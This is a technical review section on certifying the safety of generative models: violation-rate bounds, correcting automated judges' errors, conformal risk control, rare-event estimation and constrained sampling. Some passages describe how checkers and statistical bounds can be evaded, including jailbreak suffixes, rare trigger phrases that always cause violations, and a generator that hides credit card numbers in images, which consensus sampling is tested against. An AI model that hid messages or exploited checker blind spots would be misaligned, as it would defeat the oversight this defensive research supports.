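The total number of detections can make a method look safer than it is. *ScaleErasure* (2026) breaks down I2P detections by body part for several methods on a non-diffusion image generator. With UCE, the total fell 38%, from 1,042 to 646, but nearly all of the fall came from armpits, which dropped from 485 to 104. Detections of breasts, genitals, buttocks and anuses rose from 331 to 358. The paper's own method reduced these to 47.

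*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the detector's errors on images with known labels, counting only the six more sexual body parts.

| Test images | Flagged images that contained nudity | Nude images that NudeNet flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own data | 99.0% | 49.9% |
| Stable Diffusion's training data | 98.7% | 51.1% |
| Images from Stable Diffusion | 99.6% | 56.9% |

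NudeNet rarely produced false positives in these tests, but it missed between 43% and 50% of the nude images, so the true number of violations could be about twice the reported number. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) nevertheless lists false positives among NudeNet's weaknesses. False positives are probably more of a problem when evaluators count feet and bellies as nudity.

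The alternatives also have problems. Q16, a general classifier for harmful images, detected only 5.8% of the nude images from Stable Diffusion. CLIPScore values for images with and without nudity overlapped heavily, so it could not reliably separate the two. *Localized Concept Erasure* uses a larger model that processes both text and images to rate each image's safety from 1 to 5. But it ranks methods by average rating, which a few very unsafe images would barely change.

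Liu and colleagues took their generated test images from the original model, not from erased ones. Erasure can leave bodies distorted or partly covered, which might make any remaining nudity harder to detect. If so, NudeNet would miss more violations after erasure than before, and the measured improvement would be larger than the real one.

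## What can be certified by counting violations?

The direct way to bound a violation rate is to draw independent outputs under a stated distribution of conditions, run the checker on each, and compute an upper bound from the number of violations. This works however the generator produces its outputs.

### From a clean sample to a bound

If the violation rate is V, the chance that n independent outputs are all free of violations is (1 − V)ⁿ. The evaluator chooses an acceptable probability of error δ, usually 5%, and finds the rate at which this chance equals δ:

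(1 − V)ⁿ = δ, so V = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A generator with a violation rate above this bound would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. After a clean sample, the evaluator can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the bound. The 95% describes the method, which gives a false bound in at most one test in 20.

Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3, the bound is about 3/n. A clean sample of 50,000 outputs bounds the violation rate at 0.006%. Evaluators often generate that many images to compute FID anyway, so running a checker on them would add little work. But at that rate, a service with a million requests a day could still produce 60 violations daily. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean outputs. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra outputs, since going from 95% to 99% only changes the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n.

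If the sample contains k violations, the evaluator can use a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The upper bound U is the rate at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability δ:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from n. For k = 0, this reduces to the formula above.

| Violations found | Bound from 3,000 outputs | Bound from 50,000 outputs | Outputs needed for a bound of one in a million |
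|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.0060% | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.0095% | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 0.35% | 0.021% | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 0.56% | 0.034% | 17.0 million |

Jaiswal and Farooque report 100.0% satisfaction over 3,000 images. Because of rounding, this could mean no failures or one, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10% or 0.16%. Either bound is a useful guarantee for a filter on red pixels, but not for a robot that works near people.

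*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a language model's responses to one fixed prompt. It splits the error probability between a lower and an upper bound, which raises the upper bound for zero violations from 3/n to 3.7/n at 95% confidence. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, so a bound from the first setting shouldn't be applied to the second.

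Their bounds also jumped each time a harmful response appeared. An evaluator who can stop at any time could stop just before a jump, so the sample size has to be fixed in advance. Choosing among several generators causes a similar problem. If a developer tests 20 versions whose true rates are all just above the bound, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on fresh outputs, or by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests.

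### One bound for every condition

The 0.006% bound applies to the violation rate averaged over conditions. If the 50,000 images cover 1,000 ImageNet classes equally, each class has only 50. Finding no violations in those 50 bounds the class's violation rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

Each of these 1,000 bounds has its own chance of being wrong. To keep the chance that any of them is wrong to at most 5%, the evaluator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the classes. The bound for a class with 50 clean images then rises to 18%. Reducing the bound to 0.1% for every class would take about 9,900 clean images per class, or 9.9 million in total.

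The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when no class has a violation. Suppose the evaluator decides beforehand to make a claim only if all 50,000 images pass. Any class with a violation rate above 5.8% would have at least a 95% chance of producing a violation, so if all the images pass, the evaluator can bound the rate of every class at 5.8% simultaneously. But a single violation leaves the evaluator with no claim about any class, whereas with the Bonferroni correction the other 999 classes would keep their 18% bounds.

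There are too many text prompts to bound the violation rate for each one, so evaluators bound the average rate over a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of a requirement that responses to prompts designed to elicit harm be safe with probability at least 0.99. Certifying this at 95% confidence would take 299 independent prompts with no unsafe response.

Some prompts may still be much riskier than the average. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 313 harmful queries and used an automated judge to identify harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the queries. When they sampled 10,000 responses per query, 74.0% of the queries got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

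Some of these extra failures may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 on average, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe responses. Even so, one response per query can't show which queries carry a small risk.

### Violations that the checker misses

So far, the bounds apply only to the rate at which the checker flags outputs. If it catches a share s of violations, the flagged rate F is at least sV, so

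V ≤ F/s.

The evaluator therefore divides the bound by s. If s = 50% and none of 50,000 sampled outputs is flagged, the bound on the violation rate is 0.012% instead of 0.006%. False alarms only raise F, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

The evaluator also has to estimate s, and can bound it by the same method. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks that an automated judge misses. Suppose a checker catches 180 of 200 known violations. The estimate of s is 90%, with a lower bound of 85% at 97.5% confidence. If the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error each for s and the flagged rate, 50,000 unflagged outputs give an upper bound of 0.0087% on the violation rate.

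The 200 violations must be a random sample of those the generator itself produces. If its violation rate is one in 100,000, finding 200 would take about 20 million outputs, and people would have to search those outputs for violations the checker missed. Evaluators are therefore tempted to use another model's violations, but these may be easier or harder to detect.

A bound corrected for a detector's misses can still be too low if the detector misses a larger share of violations from the edited model than from the model used to measure its detection rate. NudeNet flagged 12 of the TRCE-edited model's 931 images, which gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the flagged rate. Dividing by 56.9%, the share of nude images it caught from an unedited model, raises the bound to 3.7%. But if it caught only 20% of the edited model's nude images, the correct bound would be about 10%.

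If a developer has already used the checker to filter the outputs, s is zero for any violations that remain, so a clean result gives no information about how many there are. Training or guiding a generator with the checker could cause a milder version of this problem, because the generator may learn to produce violations that the checker doesn't recognise.

### Correcting for false alarms

Ignoring false alarms keeps the bound valid but can make it far too high. In the earlier example, a classifier that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of other pictures gave a measured rate of 1.089% when the true rate was 0.1%. If f is the false alarm rate, then

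F = sV + f(1 − V), so V = (F − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that judge other models' outputs. In the example, the correction gives (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%, the true rate.

But when violations are rare, the correction is very sensitive to f. Estimating f as 0.95% instead of 1% would give a violation rate of 0.16%, while 1.05% would give 0.04% and 1.1% would give a negative number. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 40,000 pictures that people had labelled as safe. If people labelled 40,000 random outputs instead, they would find about 40 violations and get a more accurate estimate of the violation rate without using the classifier.

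Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in all three estimates. They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. The corrected intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

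Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge has the same error rate on both kinds of output, their formula implies that this rate must be below about V when V is small. A judge would have to be right about 99.9% of the time to help measure a violation rate of 0.1%. None of the seven judges they tested gave more precise estimates than human labels on Chatbot Arena, where the rates are far less extreme, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

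*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship for a pass-or-fail test. It certifies that the failure rate is below a limit α only if the judge's flagged rate is below f + (s − f)α by a margin that covers the uncertainty. This margin can make certification impossible. With the error rates from the example, a limit of 0.1% and 1,000 labelled safe outputs, the flagged rate would have to be below about 0.6%, but the judge would flag 1% of outputs even from a generator with no violations. Such a generator would need about 35,000 labelled safe outputs to have a reasonable chance of passing.

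The paper's main simulation uses a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge. The test works much better in this setting, but few developers would call a model safe just because its failure rate was below 25%. The guarantee also relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate for rare failures. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

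*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few expert labels with many from a judge, and assumes that both sets come from the same distribution. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend needs only the weaker assumption that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs and the test outputs. The share of violations may differ between the two.

Small calibration sets can also make a judge look perfect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns against treating an estimated sensitivity of 100% as known. A judge that catches all 20 known violations in a calibration set could, at 95% confidence, still miss up to 14% of violations.

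### Conformal risk control

Many checkers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Conformal risk control can bound the average of such scores. It runs the system on a set of calibration examples and uses the results to choose settings that keep the average below a limit. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but it assumes that future examples resemble the calibration ones.

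Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply this approach to language models. They run the model on N calibration prompts, and a guardrail model, which screens text for unsafe content, gives each response a probability of being unsafe. They call this probability the risk. Their first theorem converts the average risk R̂ on the calibration prompts into an upper bound r that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It takes the smaller of two bounds, one of which is the solution above R̂ to

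N[R̂ ln(R̂/r) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − r))] = ln(1/δ).

If every response has a risk of zero, this gives r = 1 − δ^(1/N), the same bound as for a clean sample. If 500 responses have an average risk of 5%, the theorem's bound at 95% confidence is about 7.5%, from the second formula.

As written, the theorem seems to bound the risk of each response, but the proof bounds only the average. An average risk of 5% could mean that every response has a 5% risk or that one response in 20 is certainly unsafe.

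The second theorem allows an evaluator to certify several settings at once. The evaluator tests each setting against a chosen risk limit and divides δ among the tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that passes has an average risk below the limit, so the developer can use any of them.

Kang and colleagues combine this with a way of generating safer text. Their system divides a response into claims, and the guardrail checks each one as the model writes it. If the guardrail flags a claim, the system erases it and tries again. A threshold determines how readily the system does this.

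The experiments used two Llama-3.1 models and two benchmarks of harmful requests, with added suffixes optimised to defeat each model's safety training. The average risk on test prompts stayed below the bounds, generally by a small margin. The new system had the lowest risk of the six methods tested. When the risk limit was 10%, risk stayed below it in every setting evaluated, and higher thresholds gave lower risks. The system took about 7 seconds per response, compared with over 40 for generating ten responses and choosing the safest.

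These results are stronger evidence for the statistics than for safety. The same guardrail is used to measure the risk and to choose which claims to erase, so its score should fall whether or not the text becomes safer. The remaining violations will tend to be those it can't detect. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. A 10% limit is also very loose. If the scores were accurate, it would allow 100,000 unsafe responses per million requests like those in the benchmarks.

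### When the prompts change

The average violation rate depends on the mix of prompts, so a bound on it can fail if users later send a different mix. If no prompt becomes more than m times as common as it was in the test, the average can rise by at most a factor of m. If m is 10, a bound of 0.006% becomes 0.06%.

No such factor protects against an attacker, who can send the same rare prompt every time. Suppose one test prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always produces a violation. These prompts add only 0.001 percentage points to the average rate, and a sample of 50,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The 0.006% bound could be correct for ordinary requests, yet a user who knows the phrase could produce a violation every time.

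Including attacks in the calibration set helps only with similar attacks. Kang and colleagues' bounds cover suffixes that a particular algorithm optimised against the tested models. They caution that new user queries or attack strategies could compromise safety after deployment. An attacker can also learn from each response and adjust the next prompt, so the prompts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

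Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. A bound for one wording may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

Random sampling becomes impractical when violations are very rare. Several groups have developed ways to estimate how often they occur without waiting for enough violations to appear.

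One approach is importance sampling, which draws outputs from a second generator that violates the property more often and corrects for the difference. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the original and second generators, then

V = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × violation(x)],

where violation(x) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and E_q is an average over outputs from the second generator. Suppose the second generator produces violations one time in ten, and each is 100,000 times less likely under the original. In 1,000 draws, about 100 violations each count as 0.00001, giving an estimate of one in a million.

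Angell and colleagues created the second generator by altering a language model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match those from ordinary sampling, and they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per query. At a rate of one in 10,000, those responses would include only one harmful response on average, so the reference values were also uncertain.

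Importance sampling doesn't automatically give a tighter certificate. If the second generator produces no violations in n draws, its violation rate is at most about 3/n. To bound the original generator's rate more tightly, the evaluator would need to know that every violation, including kinds nobody has seen, is more likely under the second generator. The method is therefore better at measuring known kinds of violation than at ruling out unknown ones.

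In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make a model choose a particular next word. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and target words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, and they obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion runs.

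The study compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal activations. One extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate can be wrong if the parts depend on each other. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

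Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out a problem with that comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so it gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into stages that are each more common. For example, if each of six stages has a probability of one in ten given the previous stage, the final event has a probability of one in a million. When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method usually performed better than extrapolation. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation could perform better because it tended to overestimate. For safety, an overestimate is often preferable, but a method that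 tends to overestimate can still underestimate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest probability of an unwanted behaviour across the prompts a model will receive after deployment. They measure this probability, p, for each test prompt, then fit a line to the ten highest values of −ln(−ln p) plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Under this fit, the logarithm of the highest p shrinks towards zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

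For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If the next two tenfold increases each shrink it by another third, it reaches about −1.8, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts is about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72% of the time. The study covered increases in scale of up to a thousandfold and didn't test changes in the kinds of prompt that users send.

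Nazeri and colleagues object that such estimates have no guarantee of accuracy. Their method finds harmful responses to a prompt and adds up the exact probabilities the model gives them. If the checker is right about those responses, the sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the violation rate. This bound can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. *BEAVER* (2025) computes both lower and upper bounds for single prompts, without sampling.

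Extrapolation is weaker than a binomial bound because it assumes that the riskiest unseen prompts follow the same pattern as the riskiest tested ones. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger phrase that always causes a violation, while the risks of other prompts rise smoothly. A test of 900 prompts would miss the trigger 91% of the time, and results from the other prompts would not reveal it. A forecast for 90,000 prompts could be far too low because about nine of them would contain the trigger. If the 900 prompts produced no violations, the binomial bound would be 0.33%, which is loose but still correct.

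## When can a generator be proved to obey a constraint?

No number of passing samples can prove that a generator always obeys a hard constraint, so a guarantee has to come from how the generator produces its outputs. Guidance would satisfy the constraint with probability one if it used the exact h, the probability that a half-finished output will end up passing, but a trained network only approximates h. Several other methods base their guarantee on something that doesn't have to be learned from data, such as an exact check or a formula.

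### Discarding outputs that fail

The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which a program checks each finished output and draws again if the output fails. The developer needs only a generator and an exact checker. The proof is trivial because the system releases only outputs that pass, and it holds however bad the generator is. The method also leaves the relative probabilities of passing outputs unchanged.

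Each accepted output takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1.7%, that is about 59 draws, and a 95% chance of at least one accepted output takes 175. A system with a time limit will therefore sometimes have no accepted output to return.

*Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues, 2025) reports pass rates for GANs that plan paths in four simulated environments. Guidance here means searching for a GAN input that produces a path satisfying the requirement.

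| | Maze | Road junction | Obstacle course | City (3-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, original GAN | 8% | 27% | 11% | 47% |
| Draws per accepted path | 12.5 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Pass rate, guidance | 100% | 72% | 96% | 99% |

None of the training paths in the maze or the obstacle course hit anything, but about nine in ten of the GAN's paths failed. Rejection sampling still produced 200 acceptable paths in about 3 seconds on average. Guidance took about 20 minutes because it ran a separate search for each path, and it didn't guarantee success.

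Rejection sampling is impractical for exact equations. In the brightness experiments described earlier, the plain CIFAR-10 model met its constraint about once in 1,000 images. Each image took 1,000 sampling steps, so each accepted image would take about a million steps.

### Restricting the last step

*Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* deals with such equations by changing the last sampling step. A standard diffusion model draws its final result from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The constrained model draws from the same distribution restricted to outputs that satisfy Ax = k, where A and k hold the coefficients and targets of the equations. The restricted distribution is also normal, with

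mean = μ + ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(k − Aμ),

covariance = Σ − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AΣ.

The term k − Aμ measures how far the original mean misses the target. The matrices in front of it divide the correction among the values and give more of it to the more uncertain ones. Suppose two uncorrelated pixels have means of 40 and 50 and variances of 4 and 1, and must add up to 100. The means add up to only 90, so the first pixel gets 8 and the second gets 2, and the new means are 48 and 52. Each pixel can still vary, with a variance of 0.8, but their covariance is −0.8, so their sum has a variance of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.6 = 0 and is always 100.

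The constraint therefore holds with probability one, whatever mean the network produces. The proof requires that the last step draws from a normal distribution, that the equations are linear and not redundant, and that nothing alters the output afterwards. The restriction must be applied at the last step because later unconstrained steps would undo it. The paper has a similar result for counts. If several counts follow independent Poisson distributions and must add up to k, the sampler can assign each of k items at random to one of the counts, with probabilities proportional to the original means.

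How a method enforces an equation greatly affects the quality of the result. In another experiment, the researchers predicted the electric charges of atoms in metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, where the charges had to add up to zero. Their method had an average error of about 0.025. An earlier method that adjusts the values one at a time also satisfied the constraint exactly, but its error was 0.327, slightly worse than the 0.324 from predicting the same charge for every atom.

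### Projecting onto the acceptable set

Projection replaces an output with the nearest one that satisfies the constraint:

P(x) = the acceptable y that minimises ‖x − y‖².

Christopher and colleagues apply the projection after every sampling step, so that the network continues from an acceptable state. If the last operation is an exact projection, the output satisfies the constraint regardless of the earlier steps. The earlier projections are meant to improve quality.

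Computing the projection is the difficult part. When the acceptable set is convex and contains a point that satisfies every constraint with some margin, the standard algorithm converges to the correct projection. An obstacle in a robot's way makes the set non-convex, because a straight line between acceptable positions on either side can pass through the obstacle. The algorithm of Christopher and colleagues stops when the violation falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. If it stops because it reached the maximum, its output may still violate the constraint.

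Zampini and colleagues extend projection to Stable Diffusion, which samples in a compressed representation and then decodes the result into an image. During sampling, their method repeatedly decodes the representation, measures how far the image violates the constraint, and adjusts the representation to reduce the violation. Their theorem relies on a final projection of the decoded image onto a convex set, not on these adjustments.

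The porosity constraint, one of their main examples, is not convex, although Zampini and colleagues describe it as a convex problem. It requires exactly K pixels to be negative. With two pixels and K = 1, (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy the constraint, but their midpoint, (0, 0), does not. The guarantee still holds because a program can sort the pixels and change the sign of as many as necessary. It can't hold for their compression task, which they say the theorem also covers, because the results still missed the target response and included some invalid shapes. For that task, they only approximate the projection with a physics simulator.

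### A safe region that tightens during sampling

Projecting pure noise onto the acceptable set can change it a lot before the picture has taken shape. Gadginmath and colleagues instead start with a region wide enough to contain the noise and shrink it until only acceptable outputs remain. They adapt a barrier function from control engineering, a formula b(x) that is zero or more when x is acceptable and negative when it isn't.

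Let xₜ be the half-finished output with t steps left. The method adds slack rₜ to the barrier, so the current margin is mₜ = b(xₜ) + rₜ. At the start, the slack is large enough to make the margin non-negative, and it falls to zero by the end. At each step, the sampler draws its random noise and then looks for the smallest correction that ensures

mₜ₋₁ ≥ (1 − c) mₜ,

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Theorem 4.2 states that if this condition holds at every step, the finished output is acceptable. The margin starts at zero or above, and each step keeps it at least as large as a non-negative number, so it never becomes negative. At the end the slack is zero, which leaves b(x₀) ≥ 0. The argument works for any network, any sequence of random noise and any shape of acceptable set, including two separate regions.

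This condition is usually too hard to solve, so the software enforces an approximate version that replaces the barrier with a straight-line approximation at each step. Gadginmath and colleagues have no bound on the total error. When the sampler adds noise, the error per step is proportional to the step size, so halving the step size halves the error per step but doubles the number of steps, and the total could stay about the same.

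The published settings also conflict with the theorem in two of the three main experiments. With those settings, the condition lets the margin shrink by only about 40% over the run. In an experiment on the Lorenz equations, the margin starts at 0.1, so it would have to end at about 0.06 or more. But the barrier can't exceed 0.001 there, so the sampler can't have met the condition at every step. The conflict is smaller in an experiment with bedroom pictures (a required 0.006 against a maximum of 0.005).

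The method still worked well in practice, with no violations reported in any of the main experiments:

- **Lorenz equations.** These three equations have solutions that trace a butterfly-shaped curve. Without the constraint, a diffusion model drew convincing butterflies that didn't solve the equations. With it, the mean squared error in the equations stayed within the limit of 0.001.
- **Bedroom pictures.** Each picture had to contain a particular window, 50 × 70 pixels in size, at a fixed position. The generator filled in a plausible room around it.
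- **Robot arm.** The arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target position and had to avoid jerky movements. The original planner broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per episode, and the constrained one never broke it in 100 episodes. Both earned the same average reward, 0.92, while planning time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds.

A developer can turn this record into a guarantee by computing b(x₀) for each finished output and drawing again if the value is negative. The method then becomes rejection sampling with a very high pass rate. The same final check would work for projection and guidance, provided the checker is exact.

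The method was less successful with Stable Diffusion, where the window came out blurred and the wrong colour. Gadginmath and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which can't be reversed exactly. But they computed the barrier on the decoded image, so a non-negative final value would have meant the image was acceptable. The straight-line approximation may be too crude for a decoder, or the corrections for different pixels may conflict.

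### Verifying regions of the latent space

A GAN is deterministic once its random input, called the latent input, is fixed, and so is a diffusion model that adds no noise after the start. Verification software can calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for every latent input in a box. Giacomarra and colleagues use such software to restrict a generator to latent inputs that provably give acceptable paths.

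They write the requirements in signal temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". At the road junction, for example, the vehicle must always stay on the road and eventually complete a left turn. The procedure has four steps:

1. A search finds a latent input whose path satisfies the requirement comfortably.
2. The verifier checks a small box around that input.
3. If every input in the box gives an acceptable path, the program enlarges the box and checks again, until the check fails or the box meets another one.
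4. After repeating this for up to 20 boxes, the generator draws latent inputs only from the boxes, with the same relative probabilities as before.

Every path from the restricted generator then satisfies the requirement. The proof assumes that the verifier's limits are correct and that the condition (the path's starting position in these experiments) stays fixed. A new starting position needs a new set of boxes, so the method isn't practical for free-text prompts.

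Each check took about two minutes for a GAN. After that, generating 200 certified paths took half a second, compared with 3 seconds for rejection sampling. Even if 20 boxes needed only one check each, the checks would take 40 minutes, and the developer would have to generate about 190,000 paths from the same starting position to save that much time. For diffusion models, each check took about two hours. Giacomarra and colleagues had to limit themselves to six denoising steps, shorter paths and simpler requirements, and they couldn't verify a diffusion model for the three-dimensional city at all.

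The boxes also probably leave out most of the acceptable paths. The procedure calculates the total probability of the boxes, but the paper doesn't report it. A rough calculation suggests that it is far below 8%, the rate at which the original GAN produced acceptable paths. The maze GAN has about 24 latent dimensions, and a box that extends 0.5 in both directions along each one has a probability of at most 0.383²⁴, or about one in ten billion. Growing a box to that size with the paper's settings would take 98 enlargements, or more than three hours of checks.

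This matters less if many latent inputs lead to similar paths, and the certified GAN's paths looked reasonably varied in the published plots. But the certified GAN will never generate a route that no box covers, whereas rejection sampling keeps every acceptable route.

### Consensus among several models

Some violations are impossible to recognise from the output. For example, a generator could hide a secret message in a picture so that no practical test can detect it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a guarantee that covers such cases without a checker. It requires k generators that can calculate the probability of any given output, as language models can. The developer assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't need to know which.

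In each round, the algorithm picks a generator at random, draws an output y and asks all k generators how probable y is. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. An output that only one generator considers likely has almost no chance of acceptance.

Theorem 5.2 states that, for any definition of "unsafe",

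violation rate ≤ R × average violation rate of the safest s generators.

In any one round, the chance of returning y equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the generators assign to y, which is at most the average probability that the safe generators assign to it. Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R times that average. For example, if two of three generators have a violation rate of one in a million and R is 10, the combined rate is at most one in 100,000, even if the third generator is malicious.

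In exchange for this guarantee, the algorithm sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the safe generators overlap. The overlap of two generators is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign. If two of three generators are safe and overlap by 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for R = 10. Guaranteeing an abstention probability below 1% takes R = 44, which raises the bound on violations to 44 in a million.

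Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 prompts with two ordinary copies of an image generator and a third version that hid a credit card number in every picture. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with R = 1 and never with R = 4. The test was close to the best possible case because the two safe generators were identical. Independently trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, and the algorithm would then nearly always abstain. It should work better for short answers with few possible wordings.

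The guarantee is also only useful if s of the generators have low violation rates on the prompt in question, and a developer needs separate evidence of that. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, work on many models at once. If a jailbreak works on all k generators, the theorem still holds, but the bound is useless.

### The written constraint and the intended one

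A proof covers the constraint as written, which may not be the one intended. The smoothness rule for the robot arm is meant to prevent sudden movements that could damage motors, but its formula limits only the average squared change in velocity, to 1.5 over about 15 positions. A path with one squared change of 22 and no other changes in velocity would pass. The rule also applies to each short sequence of movements separately, so it allows a sudden movement between sequences.

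The verified maze paths have a similar gap. The requirement applies to the robot's position at about 24 moments, but not to its movement between them. One wall occupies the rectangle from 20 to 30 across and from 0 to 30 up. The positions (19, 27) and (23, 31) are both outside it, but a robot moving straight from one to the other would pass through (21, 29), which is inside. Developers who notice this gap can close it by adding a wide enough safety margin around each wall.

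For a property such as "contains no nudity", no exact formula exists, and any errors in a learned checker carry over to the guarantee. Gadginmath and colleagues tried using image classifiers and CLIP scores as barrier functions. The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe with high confidence, so the method did not correct them. The theorem still held for the classifier's score, but it did not guarantee that the images were safe.

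Classifier errors may also explain why Mickey Mouse still appeared in 10% of Zampini and colleagues' outputs. Their classifier was just over 87% accurate on test images. They describe the method as having statistical guarantees within the classifier's confidence levels, but accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't support such a guarantee, because the sampler changes images specifically to satisfy the classifier. The method also doesn't prevent the character from reappearing after the early corrections.

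Checker errors can be especially damaging in rejection sampling when few outputs satisfy the constraint. Suppose only 1.7% of outputs satisfy it, and the checker accepts all of those but also 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 outputs, it accepts 1,700 that satisfy the constraint and 983 that don't, so 37% of the accepted outputs violate the constraint.

### Measuring distortion with FID

If an exact final check already guarantees the constraint, FID can help measure how much enforcement has changed the outputs in other ways, and it doesn't need to detect violations. Zampini and colleagues corrected decoded images and converted them back into the compressed representation during sampling. The resulting images lost essential features of the material, and their high FID reflected this.

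Gadginmath and colleagues used FID to test whether forcing a window into bedroom pictures had affected the rest of the room. They covered the window area with a uniform colour in 500 constrained and 500 unconstrained pictures and compared the two sets. FID was about 47 for all four ways of shrinking the slack. That number is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the FID between two sets of 500 unconstrained pictures, which would also be large.

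KID is more informative here because small samples don't bias it. It was about 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002, so the rest of the room had changed at least slightly. Some change is reasonable, since the rest of the room should match the window.

Another theorem in the paper uses the size of the corrections to bound the distortion, measured by KL divergence. Its proof treats each correction as a fixed shift, but the correction depends on the random noise. A corrected step lands exactly on the edge of the permitted region, and the original sampler has zero probability of landing on that edge. The KL divergence between the two sampling processes is therefore infinite, not finite as the proof concludes. This doesn't affect the safety theorem, but developers have to measure the distortion instead of relying on the bound.

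The best reference set for this purpose would usually be the original generator's passing outputs, because comparing against all of its outputs would penalise a method for obeying the constraint. Rejection sampling can supply them. At a pass rate of 1.7%, collecting 50,000 passing outputs would take about 2.9 million draws. The developer could collect this set once and use it to compare projection, barrier functions and any other faster method.
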